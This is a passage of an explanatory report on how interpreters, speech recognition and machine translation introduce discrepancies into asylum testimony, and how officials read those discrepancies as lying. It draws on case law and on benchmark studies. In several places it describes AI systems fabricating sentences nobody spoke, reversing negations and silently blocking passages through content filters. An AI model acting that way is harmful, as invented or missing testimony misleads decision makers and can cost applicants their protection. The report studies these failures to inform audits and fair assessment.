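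In another case, a Tamil man described sexual violence by two soldiers. The Home Office claimed that his witness statement mentioned one rape while a psychiatrist's report referred to repeated rape. The Home Office called the report "your account", although he hadn't written it and nobody had read it back to him. Good, as an expert witness, argued that everyday Tamil doesn't clearly separate "rape" from "sexual assault". Good later realised that the legal definitions differed too, since both soldiers' acts count as rape in England but neither does in Sri Lanka. The judge held that Good wasn't qualified to give evidence on the Tamil language, but allowed the appeal.

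Speakers also blame interpreters for their own contradictions. Määttä writes that suspects often blame the interpreter when they tell a court a different story from the one they told the police, and that such complaints are common in asylum cases too. Officials therefore have some reason to be sceptical. But without a recording they can't tell false complaints from true ones, and the interpreter may have a professional reputation to protect. Asylum applicants bear the consequences of an error whoever made it. *Mismanagement and misinterpretations in asylum interviews*, which examines Sweden and South Africa, finds that officials, interpreters and lawyers do not take joint responsibility for the interview or its outcome.

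### What carries over to AI, and what doesn't

Many of these problems remain when software replaces the interpreter. "Avani" still has no exact English equivalent, and a translation program must also choose between "foot" and "leg".

An interpreter or court reporter may get tired in the fifth hour of an interview, want to go home or worry about looking incompetent. Software doesn't have these weaknesses, but it can't alert the speaker when the record is wrong. Määttä could correct "aunt" because he remembered saying "sister" and understood that the difference mattered.

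A human interpreter can also ask what an unclear answer meant. But Home Office interpreters need the interviewing officer's permission to ask the claimant, and according to Good, those who often interrupt risk seeming incompetent. Designers could let a translation program ask questions during a live conversation, but when a program transcribes or summarises a recording afterwards, the speaker is no longer there to ask.

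Lawyers can later ask an interpreter which word the speaker used and why the interpreter chose that translation, but the interpreter may have forgotten or may be defensive. A language model can answer the same question, but it generates a new answer that may not reflect how it arrived at the original translation. Lawyers can learn more by running the same recording through the same model again to see whether the error recurs, which nobody can do with an interpreter. This is possible only if the agency has kept both the recording and that version of the model.

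The largest difference between human and machine errors may be how they spread. An interpreter who misunderstands a word affects the cases she works on, and the next interpreter may get it right. A model used in thousands of cases can make the same mistake in all of them, though its output may vary somewhat from run to run. This is an inference from how the software works, not a measured result.

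Repetition can also hide an error. Suppose a program translates Avani as "August" in both a man's application and his interview. Nobody suspects a problem because the two records agree. When a human interpreter at the appeal says "September", the man seems to have changed a date he had given twice. A different interpreter at each stage might have exposed the ambiguity earlier, although the man could also have been disbelieved earlier. Once someone finds a repeated error, the agency can search for it in every other case the program handled, if the agency kept the original speech.

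## Why is a discrepancy read as a sign of lying?

Asylum officials can rarely check an applicant's story against outside evidence. People who flee seldom bring documents or witnesses, and officials can't travel to the places they describe, as Selim, Korkman and colleagues (2022) explain in *A review of psycho-legal issues in credibility assessments of asylum claims*. Reports on the applicant's country may show that soldiers were detaining people in his district that year, but not that they detained him. So officials have him tell the story more than once and compare the versions.

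A 2005 study of Swedish migration officials found that their most common rule of thumb was to look for contradictions, according to *Untested assumptions*, a later review of the psychological research. The linguist Diana Eades describes an "ideology of inconsistency" in legal settings, where questioners undermine a witness by finding differences between the witness's accounts. Smith-Khan (2023), in *Refugee credibility assessment and the vanishing interpreter*, finds the same habit in Australian asylum decisions. In one, a Chinese man said at his hearing that he had been giving a customer material about Christianity, but the English translation of his written statement said "sending". He blamed the translator, but the tribunal member didn't accept this and took the difference as a reason to doubt him generally. The common Mandarin verb *sòng* can mean either "give" or "send", though Smith-Khan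 doesn't report which word he had written.

Some officials may also expect to be lied to. Most people assume others are telling the truth, but Selim and colleagues report that this assumption weakens or reverses among professionals whose job is to detect deception. Researchers in several countries describe a "culture of disbelief" in asylum offices. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief, can then preserve a bad first impression, and an official who already doubts an applicant has little reason to suspect the translation.

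### What the rules require

*Beyond Proof*, a 2013 study of credibility assessment in the EU by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, treats consistency as one indicator among several, along with detail, plausibility and fit with what officials know about the applicant's country of origin. It also says officials should let the applicant explain an apparent inconsistency before they rely on it. Selim and colleagues summarise UNHCR's guidance as saying that applicants should get the benefit of the doubt on points that nobody can establish with certainty, and need to show only a reasonable likelihood of persecution.

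The EU's Qualification Regulation of 2024 lets officials accept an asylum applicant's statement without documents if the applicant has made a genuine effort to support the claim, handed over the evidence he has and explained what is missing. His account must also be coherent, plausible and compatible with the available information, and he must be generally credible. An inconsistency can count against both the coherence of the account and his general credibility, and the regulation sets no minimum size for an inconsistency. A companion regulation on asylum procedure entitles him to explain inconsistencies at the interview.

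Britain's Immigration Rules contain a similar list, and Home Office interviewers must raise significant contradictions with the claimant. But for claims made since 28 June 2022, the Nationality and Borders Act 2022 has raised the standard of proof for part of the decision. The decision maker first asks whether it is more likely than not that the claimant has a characteristic that could lead to persecution, such as a political opinion, and fears persecution because of it. The lower standard of reasonable likelihood now applies only to the danger on return. Most disputes about credibility concern the first step, where a single discrepancy can now decide a close case.

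Courts in the United States used to apply a "heart of the matter" rule, which barred judges from basing an adverse credibility finding on inconsistencies outside the core of the claim. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, has explained that the REAL ID Act replaced this rule for applications filed on or after 11 May 2005. An immigration judge may now rely on an inconsistency whether or not it "goes to the heart of the applicant's claim". In a case before the Third Circuit, a judge had disbelieved a Bangladeshi man named Ahmmed because of five inconsistencies and two omissions. None directly concerned the three times he said he had suffered political violence, though the court noted that many related to other central parts of his application.

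The Act still requires judges to consider the whole case and the circumstances of each statement. This requirement helped Ignacio Balaez Serra, a Cuban who said police had beaten him in a cell. According to the notes of his first interview, he passed a kidney stone on the day of the beating, but he testified that it happened days later. He had also listed ten countries on his route to the United States, then said "about 11 or 12" at the hearing. An immigration judge had found him not credible and denied his claim.

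The Eleventh Circuit reversed that finding in *Ignacio Balaez Serra v. U.S. Attorney General* (2023). Serra had spoken through interpreters both times, and the interview notes, which were marked as not verbatim, were full of errors. In one answer he supposedly said that he "had colleagues" that night because of his kidney stone, presumably a garbled version of *cólicos*, Spanish for colic. The court also relied on an earlier case in which a man's vehicle was a "truck" in one statement and a "car" in another. Both words were translations from French, "suggesting that he was not the one making the word choice".

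A chance to explain a discrepancy gives an applicant less protection than it seems to. In *Matter of Y-I-M-* (2019), the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, held that a judge may rely on an inconsistency if somebody raised it at the hearing and the applicant could respond. But nobody has to raise an "obvious" inconsistency, so the applicant must notice and explain it unprompted. The judge may reject even a plausible explanation if another reading of the evidence is reasonable, and the Board does not consider explanations that an applicant first offers on appeal.

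These rules suit a speaker who knows what his file contains. An applicant who reads no English can't see an obvious conflict between two English texts. If he discovers the mistranslation after the hearing, the Board may treat his explanation as too late.

Adjudicators can find inconsistencies that do not exist, even without a translation error. In *Malets v. Garland* (2023), the Second Circuit vacated a Board of Immigration Appeals decision because several of the inconsistencies it relied on were not real. The immigration judge had found it unclear whether Malets, a Ukrainian, was first attacked on 6 or 9 August 2014, when Malets had described attacks on both dates. The Board had faulted his written statement for omitting a trip to Hungary, which his original application mentioned in capital letters. Malets had also testified in Russian, although his main language was Ukrainian, because the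 interpreter didn't speak Ukrainian. The court did not decide when a judge must point out an inconsistency, but it held that a trivial one cannot support an adverse credibility finding if it does not tend to suggest that the applicant made up the claim.

In February 2026 the Board of Immigration Appeals held in *Matter of R-A-U-* (2026) that a judge had clearly erred in finding a Moroccan applicant credible despite inconsistencies and omissions. In June it sent back another favourable finding in *Matter of H-I-A-H-* (2026) because the judge had not properly addressed apparent inconsistencies. A third decision, about an Afghan applicant, has bound immigration judges nationwide since 1 September. It requires them to address inconsistencies explicitly in writing before they find an applicant credible, according to *Matter of A-Q-R-K-* (2026), an explainer from AfghanEvac, an advocacy group for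 Afghans.

AfghanEvac's notes for lawyers, *Counsel annex* (2026), point out that the legal standard has not changed. American judges already needed specific reasons to disbelieve someone. But a judge who believes an applicant must now deal with every apparent inconsistency that could matter on appeal, including any that an interpreter or translation program introduced.

### Truthful accounts also change

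Officials who treat a discrepancy as strong evidence of lying assume that honest people always tell the same story. In *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories*, Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002) tested that assumption with 27 Kosovan and 12 Bosnian refugees in England. All had come through UN group programmes, and Britain had let them stay without requiring individual accounts of persecution, so they had no obvious reason to invent anything.

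Herlihy interviewed each person twice through an interpreter, three to 32 weeks apart. She asked 15 questions about a traumatic event, such as when it happened, and similar questions about a non-traumatic one. The participants rated each detail as central or peripheral to the experience. At the second interview, she repeated the questions about both events. The researchers counted the details that differed, including new ones, and divided that number by the number of details in the first account.

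Every participant's first and later accounts differed. The average discrepancy rate was 0.32, or about 32 discrepant details for every 100 in the first account, and individual rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.65. The rate also counts details people added, so it does not mean that they contradicted a third of what they had said. One man first said that the military police had "slapped around" him and others, and later said that the group had been "badly beaten".

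Among people with many symptoms of post-traumatic stress, discrepancies increased with the time between interviews (a correlation of 0.70), but the researchers found no such relationship among those with few symptoms. They had not predicted this result and warned that it might be due to chance. If it is real, a slow asylum system makes traumatised applicants look less honest the longer they wait.

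Peripheral details also changed more than central ones, though the difference was not significant in every analysis. This is a problem for the REAL ID Act, which lets judges rely on peripheral details even though honest people seem most likely to get them wrong.

The study included no liars, so it can't show whether fabricated accounts vary more than truthful ones. Both interviews also went through an interpreter, so some of the discrepancies may have come from the interpreting rather than from memory. The result still applies to most asylum interviews, which also use interpreters.

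*Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, an experiment with eyewitnesses, separated new details from contradictions. On average, about 21% of what people recalled in the second interview was new, and roughly 70% of those additions were correct. Outright contradictions were extremely rare. Details that people gave both times were 88% accurate, so repetition was some evidence that a particular detail was correct. But people who were more consistent overall were barely more accurate overall (correlation 0.16, not statistically significant).

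These witnesses had an easier task than most asylum applicants. Some gave their two interviews only two or seven days apart, whereas an applicant may have to describe years of persecution long afterwards. Still, contradictions were rare. If an honest witness seldom says "August" one day and "September" the next, a conflict like that in a translated file is a good reason to check the translation as well as question the speaker.

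Clinical evidence helps explain why some asylum accounts vary so much. *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers*, a review of medical affidavits, describes clinicians who struggled to establish when events had happened. A 75-year-old Congolese woman made events from several years sound as if they had happened within a few months. In *The texture of narrative dilemmas*, professionals who work with asylum seekers in Britain said that some people revealed traumatic events only gradually, as they came to trust someone, or after they had permission to stay. An honest first account may therefore leave out the worst events.

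American courts sometimes decline to treat a discrepancy as a sign of lying. In a case that the Eleventh Circuit discussed in Serra's appeal, a Chinese woman had not mentioned in an airport interview that she attended a Catholic church as a child. The court called her later testimony "a helpful elaboration" and noted that official questioning can intimidate someone a government has abused.

### Why officials still compare accounts

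Some applicants do lie, as *Just Tell Us What Happened to You* (Herlihy, Jobson and Turner, 2012) acknowledges. Someone who invents an arrest has no memory of it and must remember what he told the last official. He can use general knowledge to reconstruct the outline, such as a raid, a cell and a release after a bribe, more easily than the colour of the door or who else was in the cell. Officials therefore ask about peripheral details, even though honest people also forget them.

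Comparing statements also gives the applicant something she can answer. If a judge cites two conflicting dates, her lawyer can look for the original words and show where the conflict came from. An American appeal court can hardly review a judge's finding that she is not believable because of her manner. An asylum system that ignored consistency would probably rely more on demeanour and on officials' guesses about what is plausible.

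But a liar can memorise a story, and a memorised story may vary less than a real memory. A discrepancy is evidence of lying only to the extent that discrepancies appear more often in fabricated accounts than in truthful ones. To measure this difference, researchers would need real asylum cases in which they knew who had lied, and such cases are hard to find. The figures in the following example are therefore illustrative and should not be used to estimate the probability that a particular applicant is lying.

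### How an intermediary weakens the evidence

Suppose that 30% of truthful accounts and 60% of fabricated ones contain a discrepancy. A discrepancy is then twice as likely in a fabricated account as in a truthful one. This ratio of 2, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the discrepancy favours fabrication. By Bayes' rule, the odds of fabrication after seeing the discrepancy equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the official starts with even odds, a discrepancy raises them to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

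More accounts will contain a discrepancy if an interpreter or translation program creates one in 30% of cases, whether or not the person is telling the truth. Out of 100 truthful accounts, 30 already contain a discrepancy. The intermediary creates one in 30% of the other 70, which is 21 accounts, so the total is 51. Out of 100 fabricated accounts, 60 already contain a discrepancy, and the intermediary creates one in 12 of the other 40, so the total is 72.

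The likelihood ratio is now 72 divided by 51, or about 1.41. Starting from even odds, the probability of fabrication rises only to 58.5%. The discrepancy is still evidence of lying, but much weaker. An official who knows nothing about the intermediary will think the probability is 67%.

The general formula for the likelihood ratio is:

LR = [e + (1 − e) × f] / [e + (1 − e) × t]

Here *t* is the share of truthful accounts that contain a discrepancy of the speaker's own, *f* is the same share for fabricated accounts, and *e* is the probability that the intermediary introduces a discrepancy. When *e* is zero, the ratio is *f* divided by *t*. As *e* approaches 1, nearly every account contains a discrepancy and the ratio approaches 1, so a discrepancy no longer helps distinguish lies from truth. The Second Circuit expressed much the same idea when it rejected inconsistencies that have no tendency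 to suggest fabrication.

A change of this size can decide a case. Suppose an official starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that the account is fabricated. The discrepancy raises this to 57% if the official ignores the possibility that the intermediary caused it, but only to 48.5% if the official allows for that possibility. Where the official must decide whether the account is more likely true or fabricated, as in part of the British test, the official would disbelieve the applicant in the first case and believe her in the second.

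The formula assumes that the intermediary's errors don't depend on whether the account is true or on whether the speaker has already produced a discrepancy. This may not hold for real errors, since a traumatised person who speaks in fragments could be harder to transcribe than someone reciting a prepared story. As an extreme example, suppose the intermediary created a discrepancy in 50% of truthful accounts but only 10% of fabricated ones. Then 65% of truthful accounts and 64% of fabricated ones would contain a discrepancy, so finding one would give the official almost no evidence about whether the account was true. The intermediary could also create more discrepancies in fabricated accounts, if invented stories were vaguer and therefore easier to mistranslate.

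The example also assumes that intermediaries add discrepancies but never remove them. A consistent file is then as good a sign of honesty as it would be without an intermediary, because the intermediary adds discrepancies to the same share of consistent accounts from honest and dishonest speakers.

Checking the original speech makes such averages unnecessary. If both records are correct, the likelihood ratio returns to 2 in this example. If the intermediary created the discrepancy, it is no reason to disbelieve the speaker.

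### How small errors add up

An intermediary that creates a discrepancy in 30% of cases may sound unusually bad, but it could be right about almost every detail. If the probability of an error in each detail is *q*, and an account contains *n* details, the probability of at least one error is:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each detail has a 1% chance of being recorded wrongly, a record of 50 details has a 39.5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of containing at least one error. With 36 details, the chance is about 30%. An applicant may tell the story at a screening interview, at a main interview and in a witness statement. If each of these records contained 50 details, the chance of at least one error across all three would be about 78%.

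This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they often come in groups. A program that misreads one date in the Tamil calendar will probably misread the next one too, so the same average error rate could affect fewer accounts but do more damage to each. An error also becomes a discrepancy only if another version gives the same detail differently. Many discrepancies are too small to matter, although the REAL ID Act gives judges considerable freedom to decide which ones do.

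Grouped errors are especially misleading when officials count discrepancies. Suppose a judge finds three discrepancies in dates and treats each as independent evidence that favours fabrication 2 to 1. Together they favour it 8 to 1, which raises the probability of fabrication from 50% to 89%. With the weaker ratio of 1.41, it would rise to only 74%. But if all three dates are wrong because one interpreter misunderstood the calendar, the judge has found one translation error and no evidence of lying.

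The number of discrepancies also depends on how hard officials look for them. A long interview with many questions about dates, distances and names produces more details to compare and more chances for an intermediary to make a mistake. Officials usually take a detailed account as a sign of truth, but the more detail an applicant gives, the greater the risk that some of it will differ in the next record.

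## What errors do speech recognition and machine translation make in testimony?

An official who compares two accounts checks who was there, what they did and when. Speech recognition and machine translation can change any of these details by getting a single word wrong.

### Errors that change who, what or when

Speakers of Dari, the Afghan variety of Persian, can leave out the subject because the verb ending shows it. *Raftam* means "I went" and *raftim* means "we went", and in writing they differ by one letter. If software wrongly adds that letter, "I went" becomes "we went", an error similar to the one in the Pashto speaker's case. Mandarin speakers leave out subjects too, but Mandarin verbs have no such endings. If a man says only "came to the house and hit my brother", the program has to predict from the rest of the account whether there was one attacker or several.

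The Dari pronoun *ū* means both "he" and "she", so a program may translate it as "he" for a soldier and "she" for a nurse. If a man claims asylum because he is gay and the program translates the pronoun for his partner as "she", the record contradicts the basis of his claim.

Family terms cause trouble for software, as they do for interpreters. A mother's brother is *māmā* in Dari, so a program that writes "mama" replaces the uncle with a mother. Idioms are also a risk. Damian Harris-Hernandez of the Refugee Translation Project told Rest of World that people may use metaphors and turns of phrase in personal statements that make no sense if taken literally. A literal translation that does make sense is more dangerous, as "mi jefe" showed. A Persian speaker who says that someone's place was empty usually means that people missed him, but an official could think nobody was in the house.

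Names can disappear in a similar way. Dari script has no capital letters, and many names are also ordinary words. *Omid* is a man's name that means "hope", so "they took Omid away" could become "they took hope away". The English sounds like an expression of grief, and the arrest is missing from the record.

Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, collected real examples of lost negation and changed tense from commercial systems. A Lingala sentence said that Pakistan would not evacuate any citizens from China, but Google's Gemini translated it as Pakistan launching "its own person into space with China". A Nigerian Fulfulde sentence said that the White House had set up a task force on 29 January, but it was translated as saying that the White House "will release" a report on that date. Another Lingala sentence said that three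 patients had already recovered by 19 March, which GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, translated as three people surviving on that day. The same kind of error could make someone who had already fled by a certain date appear to have fled on that date.

Dates are harder still when the speaker uses another calendar. The Afghan solar year begins in March, so a program must add 621 to the year for dates through December and 622 for dates from January on. The Afghan month of Dalw 1399 fell in January and February 2021. If the program adds 621, it wrongly dates an arrest in that month to 2020. In Ethiopia, many people count the hours from dawn, so an arrest at "two o'clock" may have happened at about eight in the morning.

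A program can also mistake one language for a related one. When Bansal's team asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini for Kurmanji, a Kurdish variety common in Turkey and Syria, both produced Sorani, another Kurdish variety with a different script. Rahman (2026), in *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto*, ran OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper on 512 recorded sentences with the language set to Pashto. The large-v3 version wrote 99.2% of them in Arabic, Dari or Urdu script, using the nearest available letters for sounds that only Pashto has. According to *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), Whisper without that setting did not identify the language correctly in any of the recordings that native speakers had confirmed as Pashto.

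### How a misheard word becomes a fluent false sentence

Suppose a Dari speaker says *barādaram rā nadīdam*, "I didn't see my brother". A slamming door drowns out the first syllable of the verb, and the recognition software writes *dīdam*. The transcript is a grammatical Dari sentence that means "I saw my brother".

The translation program typically receives only this text, with no sign that the verb was uncertain, and translates it accurately. The official reads "I saw my brother" in good English. Someone who checks the translation against the Dari transcript will find no mistake, because the error is in the transcript itself.

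If the recognition software writes nonsense, the translation program may hide the error. It is trained to produce likely sentences, so it often turns a garbled phrase into ordinary English. A reader who would have questioned the garbled phrase then has no reason to suspect a mistake. Some newer systems translate speech directly, which avoids passing on a faulty transcript. But they may leave no text in the original language, so anyone checking the translation has to go back to the audio.

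In an interpreted interview, the software transcribes the interpreter's English, which may be accented. Researchers usually measure the accuracy of such transcripts by word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash had error rates of 8% to 10% on Indian, American and British English in quiet conditions, and 24% to 42% with other voices in the background.

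### Passages that nobody spoke

Speech recognition can also produce whole sentences with no basis in the audio. The best-known evidence comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which ran 13,140 short recordings of American English through Whisper in 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran the recordings twice because fabricated text tended to change between runs, while the transcription of real speech stayed the same. The runs were five days apart for speakers with aphasia and about a month apart for the others. The researchers then checked the suspicious transcripts by hand.

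The researchers found fabrications in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. In one, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly and then added several sentences, including a claim that "he killed a number of people". Of the transcripts with fabrications, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, invented names or relationships, or a false appearance of authority. The true rate of fabrication was probably higher, because the method compared two transcripts of each recording and missed any fabrication that was the same in both.

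Pauses seemed to make fabrication more likely. The fabrication rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, and recordings with a larger share of silence or background noise were more likely to contain invented text. Koenecke and colleagues didn't test whether non-native speakers face the same problem, but suggest they could. Asylum interviews also contain many pauses, because people cry, search for a date or wait while the official types.

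Whisper improved within months, and in December 2023 only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced fabrications. The researchers found no fabrications when they ran the same recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favoured its competitors.

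*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that newer recognition models, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, also produced text for at least 25% of noise recordings that contained no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) found that Whisper large-v3 did so for 40% of the speechless recordings in one test, and *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) found 87% in another. Systems can therefore invent text when a recording continues through a silence, but these figures depend heavily on the sounds in each test and don't measure how often systems fabricate text during interviews.

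Developers can reduce such fabrications. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the signals inside Whisper and cut the fabrication rate from 87% to 27%, with little loss of accuracy on real speech. The model introduced in *Whisper-Aware LLM* produced text for only 4.5% of the paper's noise recordings.

### Speech recognition in asylum seekers' languages

Whisper is a poor choice for Pashto. Rahman measured a word error rate of 90% for Whisper large-v3 on the 512 sentences. MMS-1B, a model trained on Bible readings in over a thousand languages, had an error rate of 44%, and the best model adapted to Pashto had 35%. Published error rates can be misleadingly low. One adapted model had a reported error rate of 14%, but Rahman measured 35% on a later release of similar recordings and 59% on the 512 sentences.

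All of these people were reading aloud. No public collection of spontaneous Pashto exists for testing, so Rahman extrapolated from comparable languages and estimated an error rate of 46% to 64% for the best model. If that estimate is right, the model would get about half the words wrong in an ordinary Pashto interview.

Speech recognition has been tested on spontaneous speech in some African languages. In *WaxalNet* (2026), models adapted to each language had word error rates of about 37% for Tigrinya, 25% for Amharic and 21% for Oromo. Whisper large-v3 had a rate of 164% on a set of Amharic sentences. Rates can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. Noise raises error rates even for specialised software. In *TeleASR-Amharic* (2026), an Amharic model's error rate rose from 23% on fairly clean recordings to 43% with room noise, and general-purpose models had rates of 64% to 90% in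 the same noise.

Speech recognition that supports "Kurdish" may not help every Kurdish speaker. A model adapted to Central Kurdish had a word error rate of 98% on Garrusi, a variety of Southern Kurdish, according to *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026). Some of those errors came from spelling, because Southern Kurdish has no settled standard and a correctly recognized word can be counted as wrong. But models adapted to Southern Kurdish had error rates at least 50 percentage points lower, a difference that spelling can't explain.

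The newest commercial systems are much better in some languages. On call-centre recordings in Gulf Arabic, *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) measured an error rate of about 19% for OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe and 39% to 45% for its older GPT-4o Transcribe. The model can matter as much as the language. In *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a test of speech understanding, Gemini 3 Flash scored 98 out of 100 on Iraqi Arabic and 75 on Amharic, while OpenAI's gpt-audio-mini scored 24 on Amharic.

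### Translation into and out of English

In 2026, Bansal and colleagues tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and several language models on 2,100 sentences, mostly about health and the pandemic. One of their main scores was BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human translation of the same text. It runs from 0 to 100, and they treated 30 as the minimum for a usable translation. The table gives the best BLEU score any system achieved.

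| Language | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Pashto | 43.5 (Google) | 24.6 (Google) |
| Kurdish (Kurmanji) | 42.8 (Google) | 17.1 (Microsoft) |
| Dari | 42.0 (Google) | 22.5 (Microsoft) |
| Somali | 39.7 (Google) | 18.2 (Google) |
| Kurdish (Sorani) | 37.6 (Gemini) | 10.9 (Microsoft) |
| Tigrinya (Eritrean) | 27.4 (Gemini) | 6.2 (Google) |
| Spanish, for comparison | 55.5 (Microsoft) | 56.8 (GPT-5.4) |

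Scores are not fully comparable between languages, partly because BLEU gives lower scores to translations into languages that pack a lot of grammar into each word. The gap between translation into and out of English still matters for testimony, because a claimant's answers are translated into English, while the official's questions and any read-back are translated out of it. If a question is mistranslated, the claimant can truthfully answer something the official never asked.

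The researchers also had people rate some of the English translations. For Eritrean Tigrinya, four evaluators compared 168 sentences from each of two systems with a correct English version. They judged that 11.3% of Microsoft's sentences and 6.6% of Gemini's contained a critical error, meaning the translation was incomprehensible or could seriously mislead. For Hindi, no evaluator put the figure above 2.4%.

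If such errors are independent, a 20-sentence account has about a 74% chance of containing at least one error at Gemini's error rate and about a 91% chance at Microsoft's. The error rate for real testimony could be higher or lower than for health texts, and officials would notice some of these errors because the English would make no sense.

Some translations bore no relation to the original. GPT-5.4-mini translated a sentence in Dinka, a language of South Sudan, about screening patients with fever as a statement that people are "lazy, foolish, and full of anger and hatred". Evaluators found critical errors in 38% to 60% of Gemini's translations from Dinka. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 more often returned a message that it couldn't translate reliably, doing so for 62% of the Dinka sentences. This failure is safer for testimony, because an official who gets no translation knows to find an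 interpreter.

Content filters can also cause missing output, regardless of how well a model translates. Filters on OpenAI's models blocked 17% of GPT-5.4's translations from Sorani, often because they wrongly detected hate speech or similar material. Excluding the blocked sentences raised its BLEU score from 28 to 34. An account of torture or rape might well trigger such filters more often than health advice does, and a blocked passage could later look like something the applicant did not mention.

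Fabrication seems much rarer in well-supported languages. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 million translations by four commercial models from English into 11 major languages. Other models flagged possible failures, and linguists confirmed 5,435 of them, or about one in every 3,000 translations. These included outputs in the wrong language as well as invented details. In one case, the speaker had got a television box, and the Chinese translation added that it came from Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

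Seventeen models were then tested on the same sentences and failed on 33% to 84% of them. Every sentence had already caused at least one model to fail, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. They do suggest that some sentences cause trouble for many models, so a second model may not be an independent check on the first. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since provided about 351,000 translation samples in which professional translators marked any fabrications, so that developers can test detection tools in 38 language pairs.

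### One wrong word in a hundred

Suppose an applicant's 100-word statement includes the sentence "My brother was not at home when the soldiers came." The transcript has "now" instead of "not" as its only error, so its word error rate is 1%. At the next interview the applicant again says that the brother was away, and this is recorded correctly, so the official now has conflicting records of whether the brother was at home.

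Another transcript of the same statement omits "the" six times. Its word error rate is 6%, but every fact is right. A buyer who compared the two systems by word error rate would choose the other one because its rate is lower, even though its transcript wrongly places the brother in the house.

BLEU has the same weakness. It compares single words and sequences of two, three and four words with a reference translation. If a translation of the statement has "now" where the reference has "not", and the passage counts as one continuous text, 99 of the 100 single words match, along with 97 of 99 pairs, 95 of 98 triples and 93 of 97 sequences of four. The score is the geometric mean of these fractions:

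BLEU = 100 × (99/100 × 97/99 × 95/98 × 93/97)^(1/4) ≈ 97

Google's guide to BLEU describes scores above 60 as "often better than human". A good translator who wrote "troops" instead of "soldiers" and "arrived" instead of "came" would score lower than the program that reversed the fact.

COMET is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation. It can recognise synonyms, and one version, COMET-QE, needs no reference translation. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) tested whether a translation with a good score keeps track of people. They took 360 short English texts, each about one person, and had four small open models translate them into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. Native speakers then counted the people in each translation.

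EuroLLM 22B had the highest or joint-highest COMET-QE score in every language, but its translations gave the wrong number of people, or no clear number, in about 22% of cases. Gemma 3 12B scored slightly lower but made the same errors in 12%. The usual cause was a change of gender partway through, so that "her day" and "his career" seemed to belong to two people. The researchers cite the Afghan "I" and "we" case as an example of the consequences such errors can have. They tested translation from English, which requires the program to add gender that English nouns lack, so these rates don't apply to an applicant's answers translated into English.

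In a second experiment, language models playing a negotiation game exchanged messages through translation programs. In 46 messages, "disarmament" became "armament". Translation setups with more of these reversals tended to have more failed moves in the game, but their COMET-QE quality scores were not noticeably lower (correlation 0.08). The score did fall sharply with some other problems, such as mismatched numbers, but an agency can't tell from a good score whether the software preserves the facts that matter in its cases.

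Scores for spoken translation can also depend on the speech recognition program used, because researchers usually turn the translated speech back into text before scoring it. In *NaijaS2ST* (2026), the same set of Gemini 3.1 translations from Yorùbá into English scored 65.4 with one recognition program and 58.6 with another.

### The best models and the ones in use

None of these translation tests measures what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Bansal and colleagues used small versions of Gemini and Claude and switched off GPT-5.4's step-by-step reasoning, partly because the reasoning led to blank output and made translation into low-resource languages slow and costly. Newer models may make far fewer material errors, but nobody seems to have published a test of them on asylum testimony.

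Agencies may also be using much older software. Whisper dates from 2022, yet *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes it as the system used in practice, regardless of the rankings. Developers have trained other recognition models on Whisper's transcripts, which can pass its faults on to products with different names.

Little is publicly known about what immigration agencies use for translation. Rest of World reported in 2023 that three large translation companies with US immigration contracts advertised machine translation, but each agency decides whether to use it. It also cited a 2019 report that American officers were told to check asylum applicants' social media accounts with Google Translate. The Big Word, a British company that lists the Ministry of Justice among its clients, offered governments services in Pashto and Dari and was promoting a product that used machine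 translation.

A translation product's quality can change over time, so a lawyer can't tell from its name alone how good it was on a particular day. Google Translate's BLEU score from Somali into English was 37.6 in 2023, fell to 20.0 in 2025 and recovered to 39.7 in 2026. If an applicant's statement was translated with it in 2025 and a supporting letter in 2026, the two could conflict because Google had changed the software in between.

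Machine translation comes closest to professional quality for edited text in well-supported languages. Evaluators gave Hindi translations by Microsoft an average score of 4.5 and those by Gemini 4.8, on a scale where 5 means fluent, complete and almost like human work. Some of the highest BLEU scores may be inflated, because parts of the test are public and could have been in the systems' training data.

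To judge current software for use in testimony, researchers would need to compare it with professional interpreters on the same recorded interviews and count how often each gets people, dates and negations wrong. No such study seems to exist for Pashto, Dari, Tigrinya, Kurdish or Somali, and no published benchmark appears to test calendar conversion in spoken accounts. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), from Koenecke's group, calls for audits that involve the affected communities and can keep up with changes in the software. Asylum agencies that keep their interview recordings already have the material for such an audit.

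## What do AI summaries of asylum interviews get wrong?

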